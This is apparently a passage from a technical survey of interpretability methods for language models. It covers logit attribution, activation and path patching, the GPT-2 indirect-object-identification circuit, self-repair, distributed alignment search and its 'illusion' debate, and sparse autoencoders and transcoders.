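An attribution score shows where a computation happens but not what it does. Two heads could both score 2 even if one copied the name "Mary" and the other passed on the position where "John" first appeared. Ferrando and colleagues therefore treat locating a behaviour and decoding the information behind it as separate tasks. To find out what a head does, researchers also examine where it attends, what it writes, and how its effect changes with the replacement value.

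### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) uses the terms of the logit sum given earlier as scores. For a logit difference, it compares the vector $h_c$ that component $c$ wrote at the last position with the unembedding vectors of the two names:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = h_c \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

One forward pass gives the scores of all components. For a neuron with activation $n$ and output vector $w$, the score is $n\,w \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$. A head's score also splits into one term for each position it attended to.

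DLA misses every effect that passes through a later layer. Suppose an early head writes a signal in a direction that directly affects neither name's logit, and a later head responds to the signal by raising the logit difference by 3. DLA gives the later head 3 and the early head 0, even though removing the early head would also lower the logit difference by 3. Heads that write only at earlier positions always score zero, because the unembedding at the last position never uses their output directly.

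McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the gap between layers' direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts. Replacing an early layer's output changed the answer's logit considerably, although early layers had almost no direct effect on it. DLA is therefore good for finding components that affect the logit directly, but poor for finding those that act through later layers.

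### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching captures direct and indirect effects together. The experimenter runs the model on a counterfactual prompt and stores the component's output, $\tilde h$. In a run on the original prompt, the experimenter then replaces the component's output $h$ with $\tilde h$ and lets all later layers respond. If $F$ is the logit difference, the score is

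$$F(x) - F(x \mid h \leftarrow \tilde h)$$

Testing each component requires a separate run of the model. In GPT-2 small, testing all 144 attention heads at each of 14 token positions takes 2,016 runs, and testing every neuron at each position takes more than 500,000.

Attribution patching estimates all these results from the gradient:

$$F(x) - F(x \mid h \leftarrow \tilde h) \approx (h - \tilde h) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}$$

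This first-order, or straight-line, approximation takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many components there are. The same passes can also score every connection between components.

The approximation fails when the slope changes between $h$ and $\tilde h$. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions and puts a weight of 0.99 on the first. The slope of the softmax there is about 0.01. A patch that lowers the first position's score by 9.2 before the softmax would reverse the weights. The first position's weight would fall by 0.98, but the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.09. A component that controls this head's attention could therefore appear unimportant.

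Ferrando and colleagues describe two improved versions of attribution patching. AtP* is designed to reduce such false negatives. The other version, based on integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two activations, which produces more faithful circuits but requires more passes.

### Path patching

Activation patching shows that a component matters, but not which later component uses its output. Path patching tests one connection, from a sender to a receiver. Wang and colleagues developed it for the IOI study, and it works as follows:

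1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's counterfactual output, but hold all other heads at their original values. Save the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the saved input, and let everything after it respond.

The change in the logit difference measures the connection's effect. Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, so the sender cannot act through a third head, but it can still act through MLP blocks, which the method recalculates. A "direct" effect in the IOI study therefore includes routes through MLPs, whereas DLA excludes them.

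The receiver can also be a head's query, key or value input. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from its own position with a key from each earlier position, then collects values from the positions it attends to. Path patching can replace any one of these inputs, so it can show whether a sender changes where the head attends or what the head copies.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the answer back from the logits. They used matching sentences with three unrelated names as counterfactuals. Their circuit has 26 heads and contains 1.1% of the head-position pairs in GPT-2 small. The table follows the order of the calculation for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

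| Type of head | Number | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records which word came before |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Signals the same by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers Name Movers away from "John" |
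| Name Mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | Takes over if the Name Movers are missing |

Patching the path from each head to the logits caused a large drop for three heads, the Name Movers, and a large rise for two others, the Negative Name Movers. The more the Name Movers attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vector of a name through each head's weights and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. This happened in over 95% of cases for the Name Movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. The Negative Name Movers behaved in the same way with the opposite sign, perhaps to limit the model's confidence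 when it is wrong.

**From the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers.** Wang and colleagues then investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and found four earlier heads that affected their queries. Patching all four at once moved the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so they named these the S-Inhibition heads, where "S" stands for "subject".

Path patching did not reveal what these heads sent. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced their outputs with outputs from six kinds of sentence, which changed the names, their order, or both. The logit difference roughly followed

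$$2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 when its signal matches the original and −1 when it points to the other name. For an unrelated name, $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0. The position of the first "John" therefore had more than twice the effect of the name itself.

The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but send information about the position of the first. Patching their values identified two Duplicate Token heads and two Induction heads that detect the repeated name and write this information at the second "John". Changing only the position signal in these four heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop seen when it was changed in the S-Inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping their positions caused less than 8%. Testing the S-Inhibition heads' keys added one Duplicate Token head and two Induction heads with less distinct attention patterns.

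An Induction head finds the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. To find "went", it needs a record there that the previous word was "John". Patching the Induction heads' keys at "went" identified two Previous Token heads that supply this record. They were also the two heads that attended most strongly to the previous token on random token sequences.

If the model relies on detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

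Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from it and from the full model. The results stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original value, so the full model has routes that the circuit lacks. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

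The study also left the MLP blocks intact. The model could still do the task when any single block other than the first was removed, but not when all the later blocks were removed together. The circuit therefore describes how attention moves information between positions but leaves much of the processing in between unexplained.

### Information flow routes

Path patching requires a counterfactual prompt and many runs. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduces a method that uses one ordinary forward pass. The method starts at the final vector, finds the vectors that sum to it, keeps the important ones, and repeats this for the positions and layers they came from. The result is a graph of the routes that lead to the prediction.

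If a vector $y$ is the sum of several vectors $z_j$, each one's importance depends on how close it is to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method divides the proximities by their sum, which gives shares that add up to 1, and discards shares below a threshold.

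For example, suppose the three vectors are (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (4, 2). Their proximities are 5, 2 and 0, so their shares are 71%, 29% and 0%. The last vector changed the total but gets no share because it points the opposite way. This rule can therefore overlook components that oppose a result.

On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, along with several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared for sentences with three different names, these general-purpose heads disappeared, which suggests that the routes mix heads specific to the task with heads the model uses for most text. *The Same But Different*, which compared multilingual models in 2024, similarly found that the method needs no matched prompts but tends to select more generic components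 and larger circuits than path patching.

Ferrando and Voita also used their method to examine the choice of counterfactual. In one well-known task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. An earlier patching study had used prompts with a starting year ending in 01 as counterfactuals. The heads that compare numbers stayed important on those prompts, since the model still has to avoid 00, but became less important when the starting year ended in 00. Patching with a counterfactual that still requires the task can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

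The method processed 50 IOI prompts in 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search that uses patching. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026, *Every Component Is a Lookup*) point out that the faster method's token scores do not depend on the target token, so they cannot explain why the model preferred "Mary" to "John". Their method also needs no interventions, but it starts from a chosen logit. It recovered the main connections of the IOI circuit.

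### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) extends DLA to indirect effects. DLA compares every component's output with a fixed target, the unembedding vector of the answer. As LTP moves back through the layers, it expands the target to include directions that later components turn into support for the answer. In the earlier example, the later head adds the flag's direction to the target, so the early head that wrote the flag gets credit.

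After one forward pass, LTP starts with the unembedding vector and updates the target $t$ at each layer:

$$t_{\text{mid}} = t_{l+1} + g_{\text{MLP}}(t_{l+1}), \qquad t_l = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{attn}}(t_{\text{mid}})$$

The first term in each sum represents the path that bypasses the block, and the function $g$ traces the target back through the block. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the target at that point. One backward pass therefore scores all heads and neurons.

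The nonlinear steps again need a rule for dividing credit. In an attention head, LTP gives half the credit to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. In models such as Llama, each neuron multiplies a content value by a gate that controls how much of it passes, and LTP splits the credit equally between the value and the gate. LTP uses the same approximation for the softmax as AttnLRP, so the scores are not exactly complete.

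Jantsch and colleagues ranked components with LTP and several other methods. They then measured the answer's probability as they kept or removed more of the top-ranked components, replacing the removed ones with zeros. The table gives the area under the curve for keeping components minus the area for removing them, as a percentage of the original probability, and higher scores are better.

| Ranking method | Facts, Llama 3.1 8B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Facts, Qwen2.5 32B | IOI, Qwen2.5 32B |
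|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 | 187.6 | 126.9 |
| Size of head outputs | 92.8 | 92.9 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 | 51.7 | 54.1 |
| Information flow routes | 34.4 | 29.1 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Random order | 7.8 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

LTP had the best result in three of the four columns. Ranking heads by the size of their outputs did better on IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, and also in the smaller Qwen3 4B. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had the higher total.

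Values above 100 should be read with care, because they mean that the model gave the answer a higher probability with most components removed than when it was intact. In the Llama IOI test, the probability rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as components that lower it were restored. Oskin's experiments showed that replacing the rest of the network with zeros removes much of the suppression of an answer. This raises the score even though it moves the model away from its normal behaviour.

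A comparison with activation patching avoids that problem. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B with both methods on 200 IOI prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads appeared in both top-20 lists. Among heads with a clear causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

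The rule for dividing credit also affects the results. On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, giving 90% of a neuron's credit to the gate instead of 50% raised the total from 87.7 to 153.4, but the same change worsened the result for token scores on film reviews. An equal split is a reasonable default, but these results don't show that any one division is correct.

On reading-comprehension prompts, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371. On short factual prompts, they took 5 and 15 seconds. Jantsch and colleagues did not time attribution patching, which would be a closer comparison because it needs only one more forward pass than LTP. LTP relies on linear approximations, so it may miss components that matter mainly in combination with others.

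### Self-repair

Removing the Name Movers barely harmed the IOI answer because other heads took over. McGrath and colleagues found the same self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

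Rushing and Nanda (2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*) extended this to single heads and ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the answer's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, in models of several families and sizes.

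Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step and requires no other component to take over. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing by its size increases everything that remains. If the divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta D$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

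Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

Individual neurons can also restore part of the logit lost when a head is removed. If a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In tests on the final MLP layer, a few neurons often accounted for much of the restored amount, but they differed between prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron ranked in the top ten by amount restored on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

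The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction, so we can't correct a removal score by a fixed percentage. Rushing and Nanda think most circuit searches still find the main heads, because a few heads have far larger effects than the rest and repair is usually incomplete. It is less certain whether components near the cut-off belong in the circuit.

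A better choice of intervention can reduce the problem. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation divisor fixed and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most. Path patching also helps, since it can prevent later heads from responding to the change.

Patching sets of components can reveal backups. One approach, adapted from *ContextCite*, removes random sets of components and fits a linear model to the effects, but redundant components share the credit only if enough of the sets remove them together, which may be rare. If each run removes a random 10% of heads, only one run in a thousand will remove all three Name Movers. Wang and colleagues instead found the eight backups by deliberately removing all three and repeating path patching.

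Another approach learns a mask, which assigns each component a number that controls how much of its output passes through. Training adjusts all the numbers at once to preserve the model's answer with as few components as possible. This accounts for how components act together without testing every combination. However, when either of two components is enough, the smallest mask keeps only one, so the resulting circuit can perform the task but leave out backup components.

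## Which directions in the model's activations carried the information?

In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the S-Inhibition heads send two signals, the repeated name and its position. A single score for a head can't separate them, so to score each signal we have to split the vector that the head writes.

The architecture already divides a model's activations into neurons, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A concept may then correspond to a direction that combines hundreds of neurons, which researchers have to find.

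### Splitting a vector by projection

Let $h$ be an internal vector and $v$ a direction of length 1. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$, and multiplying $v$ by this number gives the projection of $h$ onto $v$. In matrix form the projection is $Ph$, with $P = vv^\top$. For a subspace with several perpendicular directions of length 1, $P$ is the sum of their matrices. Any vector then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

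$$h = Ph + (I - P)h$$

For example, let $h = (4, 2)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product is 4, so $Ph = (2.4, 3.2)$ and the remainder is $(1.6, -1.2)$. If a later step adds the two numbers in $h$, the result is 6, with 5.6 from $Ph$ and 0.4 from the remainder. We can follow the two parts separately through every linear step, but nonlinear steps need a rule for dividing credit, as they do for tokens and components.

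The two parts add up to $h$ for any choice of $P$, even a random one, so additivity is no evidence that a subspace means anything. A stronger test is subspace patching, which replaces only the part inside the subspace with its value from another prompt:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (I - P)\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}$$

As with activation patching of whole components, the change in the output is the score.

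### What a probe can read off

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. A linear probe calculates $w \cdot h + b$ for an internal vector $h$ and might predict that the repeated name came first in the sentence if the result is positive. The weight vector $w$, rescaled to length 1, gives a candidate direction. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the property is decodable, meaning that $h$ contains enough information to recover it.

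But a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a toy network that takes a number $x$, calculates three internal values and combines them into an output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, and only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output. A probe could read $x$ perfectly from $h_1$, but changing $h_1$ never affects the output because its weight is zero.

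Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem with refusal. Activations in one layer may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encoded another concept that influences both those activations and the refusal. They also cite cases in which a probe was accurate but pushing the activations along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. A probe's direction is therefore a hypothesis about what the model uses, and testing it requires an intervention.

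### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes the intervention part of the search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, train a subspace so that patching it has the effect predicted by a causal model, which is a short description of how the network might solve the task. For IOI, the causal model could first determine whether the repeated name came first or second, and then choose the name in the other position. The search works as follows:

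1. Choose a variable in the causal model, a place in the network and the size of the subspace.
2. Run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, and patch the subspace from the source into the base.
3. Make the same swap in the causal model, and record the answer it predicts.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to make the network's answer match the prediction, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
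5. Repeat over many pairs, and test the subspace on new ones.

Suppose the base prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source reverses the first two names. The right answer to both is "Mary". In the base, the model has to avoid the second name. If the patch transfers only the position signal from the source, the model will avoid the first name instead and answer "John". Neither prompt normally produces "John", so a patch that only copied the source's answer would fail the test.

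Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network and the causal model give the same answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with matching answers}}{\text{number of swaps tested}}$$

A small network from Geiger and colleagues represents its two inputs along separate directions that don't match its neurons, so a search limited to neurons would miss them. The network computes whether both inputs are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two internal values, adds them, and outputs "true" if the total exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the internal values (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should therefore change the output to true. But replacing only the first internal value for (0, 1) with the one for (1, 1) gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the output stays false. If we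 instead undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate and rotate again, we get (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the output is correctly true.

In a larger test, a network was trained to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Geiger and colleagues proposed a causal model that first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In the network's first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two checks with an IIA of 1.00, where chance is 0.50. Alignments with groups of neurons did worse. A brute-force search reached 0.60, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the DAS solution reached 0.73.

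A perfect IIA doesn't establish what a subspace represents. In BERT, an early Google language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 that seemed to record whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second search inside that subspace found separate parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the apparent representation of entailment was a pair of word representations. The same search in the equality network did no better than chance, so that network represented whether the objects matched without storing which objects they were.

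A powerful search can also raise IIA when there is little in the network to find. On networks with random weights, DAS raised IIA above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, but not when it was small. Searches that allow curved transformations instead of rotations have even more freedom. Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, such a search could align any causal model with a network. A high IIA is therefore more convincing when the search is linear, the subspace is small and a random network scores poorly. Researchers normally choose the size of the subspace by hand, but *Boundless DAS*, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it during training.

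*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses DAS to follow the position signal for IOI in GPT-2 small, looking for one direction at the final token in each of several places. IIA was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8 (counting from 0), 48% in the output of that layer's attention block, and about 70% in the residual stream afterwards. This agrees with the circuit, in which the S-Inhibition heads write the signal in layers 7 and 8. However, a direction within any single head of layer 8 had an IIA of 0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal spans several heads. But a single head could carry the signal and still score 0%, because the other heads still send the original signal and may outweigh the change.

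### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues argue that a subspace patch can change the answer as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. This can happen when the patched direction combines two others:

- A disconnected direction varies with the property of interest, but nothing later in the network responds to it.
- A dormant direction can change the output, but it stays almost constant on normal prompts.

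In the toy network, $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the internal values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, because $h_1$ has zero weight and $h_2$ is zero in both runs.

Now patch along the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The source extends further along $v$ than the base does, by $4/\sqrt{2}$, and the patch adds this much of $v$ to the base:

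$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is now $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched $h_3$, which does carry the input. The difference between the two runs came from $h_1$, but the patch moved half of it into $h_2$, which has a large output weight. This set $h_2$ to 2, a value it never takes on normal inputs.

In GPT-2 small, an MLP block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues expect that if two heads communicate through the residual stream, most MLP blocks between them will contain a misleading direction. The signal in the stream also affects the neurons, so some disconnected direction will vary with it. The block's output weights can write in almost any direction,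 so some dormant direction could imitate the signal.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the MLP block in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers but contributes little to the IOI circuit. They used DAS to search for the position signal there and in the residual stream after the layer. In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference means that the two names' logits are equal on average. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that has no effect on later steps. For the residual stream, they counted as connected only the part that the Name Movers use to direct their attention.

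| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answer changes to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the activation along the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although replacing the whole MLP activation slightly shifted the logits toward the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of its effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search probably hadn't found something the block had learned.

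The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test. It was also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the names. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.03 for random ones. The S-Inhibition heads write along this direction, and the Name Movers read from it. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream because everything that passes between layers at a position has to go through it.

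The illusion also matters for editing facts. The editing method ROME can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by changing the weights of one MLP block. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in blocks that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that ROME's edits closely resemble interventions on a single direction, and that these interventions had almost no effect without their disconnected part. An edit can therefore work by opening a new path, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

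### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues argue that these patches reveal facts about how the network represents information, and they reject the word "illusion". They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the toy network, $h_3$ is the obvious direction to patch, but its vector (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from 1 to 5 with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test $h_3$ appears to be illusory too.

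This calculation depends on the length of the second part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length-1 directions used in subspace patching. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen the gap, but in this network it closes the gap, since the patch then gives exactly 5. The connected part of the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. With only one output, the network has only one connected direction, so both calculations patch the same line and the test can't separate good directions from bad ones. The example therefore shows that the test can be uninformative, but not that it rejects good directions. Wu and colleagues are still right that natural activations often vary along directions that later steps ignore, so having a disconnected part is not enough to discredit a direction.

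Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to count as a discovery. An IIA of 4.2% means the patch almost never changed the answer, which they would read as a failure to find the signal. The logit difference can fall sharply even when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the probability of "Mary" against "John" drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still answers "Mary". Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the logit difference, even if patching it alone can't change the answer.

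The experiment on facts has a different weakness. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction passes this test if patching along it makes the model return the source's answer, which many directions could do. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested new names, objects and sentence templates.

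Both groups agree on the main measurements, as Wu and colleagues also found an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They disagree about what the effect of the MLP direction means. The block could contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch could disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues admit that their results don't rule this out, but they think it unlikely, because the effect survives random weights and would have to occur in nearly every MLP block along the route. Wu and colleagues would consider such an effect interesting evidence of latent causal structure. The patch shows what the network can do in an unusual state, but there is little evidence that the MLP direction explains how GPT-2 small solves normal IOI prompts, since replacing the whole activation didn't harm the answer.

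Penalising unnatural states during the search can reduce the risk. Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS that pulls each patched vector towards the average of natural vectors with the same values of the causal variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. They caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the patch avoids dormant paths.

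### Dividing the space without labels

DAS can only find variables that a researcher has included in a causal model. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides the whole space into perpendicular subspaces using activations alone. Its method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), assumes that many concepts come in groups whose members exclude each other. For instance, the previous word can be "the" or "under", but not both. A model can store such alternatives in overlapping directions because no two occur at once, while concepts that occur together need separate subspaces.

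If the division is right, each subspace should contain the members of one group, and the activations inside it should cluster around a few lines. Each point then has a close neighbour. A wrong division mixes groups and spreads the points out. NDM therefore looks for a rotation $R$ that minimises the distance to the nearest neighbour within each subspace:

$$\min_R\ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \sum_{n} \text{distance}\left(\hat h_n^{(s)},\ \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right)$$

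Here $N$ is the number of activations, $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated activation $n$ in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is the nearest neighbour of $n$ in that subspace. NDM starts with small subspaces of equal size. During training, it measures how much information each pair of subspaces shares and merges pairs that share too much, so it learns the subspaces' sizes as well as their directions.

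In GPT-2 small, several subspaces of layer 4 encoded recognisable information about one occurrence of the word "a". One encoded the current word, another the previous word "under", a third the position in the text, and a fourth the topic (licences and permission). These four subspaces kept the same roles on other inputs, but some others changed roles or had no clear interpretation.

Huang and Hahn also used patching to test whether the effect of a known variable was concentrated in one subspace. Four tests used the IOI circuit, and the fifth used a known circuit for completing a range of years with a later year. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when a single subspace has nearly all of the effect. NDM's average score over three ways of scaling the effects was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by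 clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder, 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on principal components, and 0.21 for a random rotation. However, for the repeated name in layer 8, NDM's unscaled result was 0.50, compared with 0.74 for the clustered directions. Huang and Hahn reported NDM's results for the settings that scored best on these same tests, so the average may overstate its performance on new variables.

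Huang and Hahn tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, uses different subspaces to copy an answer from the prompt and to recall one from its own knowledge. One prompt stated that Max Planck had won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked the model to complete the same claim. The model could repeat "Literature" or recall "Physics", and it followed the text on about 60% of such prompts. Huang and Hahn then patched in activations from prompts with an invented name, which the model knew nothing about. Patching one subspace, with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, made the model follow the text every time. When they instead disrupted the match between the two mentions of the name, patching this subspace had no effect, but patching a different one with 64 dimensions did. This is good evidence that copying and recall use separate subspaces, but the patches covered all token positions at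 once, so they don't show where in the text each subspace matters.

NDM uses the same subspaces for every prompt, so their projections always add up to the full vector and we can score each one. But the subspaces are coarse. The initial ones had at least 32 dimensions, so a variable with only two values, such as the position signal in IOI, would have to share its subspace with other information.

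### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into much smaller pieces. Its encoder calculates an activation $f_i$ for each direction $d_i$ in a large dictionary and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder then adds up the remaining directions to reconstruct the original vector:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Training reduces the error while keeping few directions active, either by penalising activity or by allowing only a fixed number, as in the TopK method. Researchers usually call the learned directions features and name them after the texts that activate them. If we again hold the last normalisation step fixed, a feature at the final position contributes $f_i\, d_i \cdot u$ to a token's logit, where $u$ is the token's unembedding vector.

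A feature's activation differs from a projection because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. With $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the vector (2, 0) consists entirely of the first feature, but its projection onto the second direction has length 1.2. Separate projections would count this overlap twice, but an SAE can set the second feature's activation to zero.

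SAE training doesn't take the model's behaviour into account. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a good reconstruction shows that a sparse set of directions can describe the activations, but other sets might do equally well. A text description that predicts when a feature is active is evidence of correlation, and such descriptions can score well even for random structure. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect.

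### Attribution graphs

To trace a feature back to the prompt, we have to trace it through the MLP blocks. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this is difficult with SAEs because each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids these neurons by predicting an MLP block's output from its input through a small number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

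Replacing all the MLP blocks with transcoder features produces a model that only approximates the original. For an 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure.

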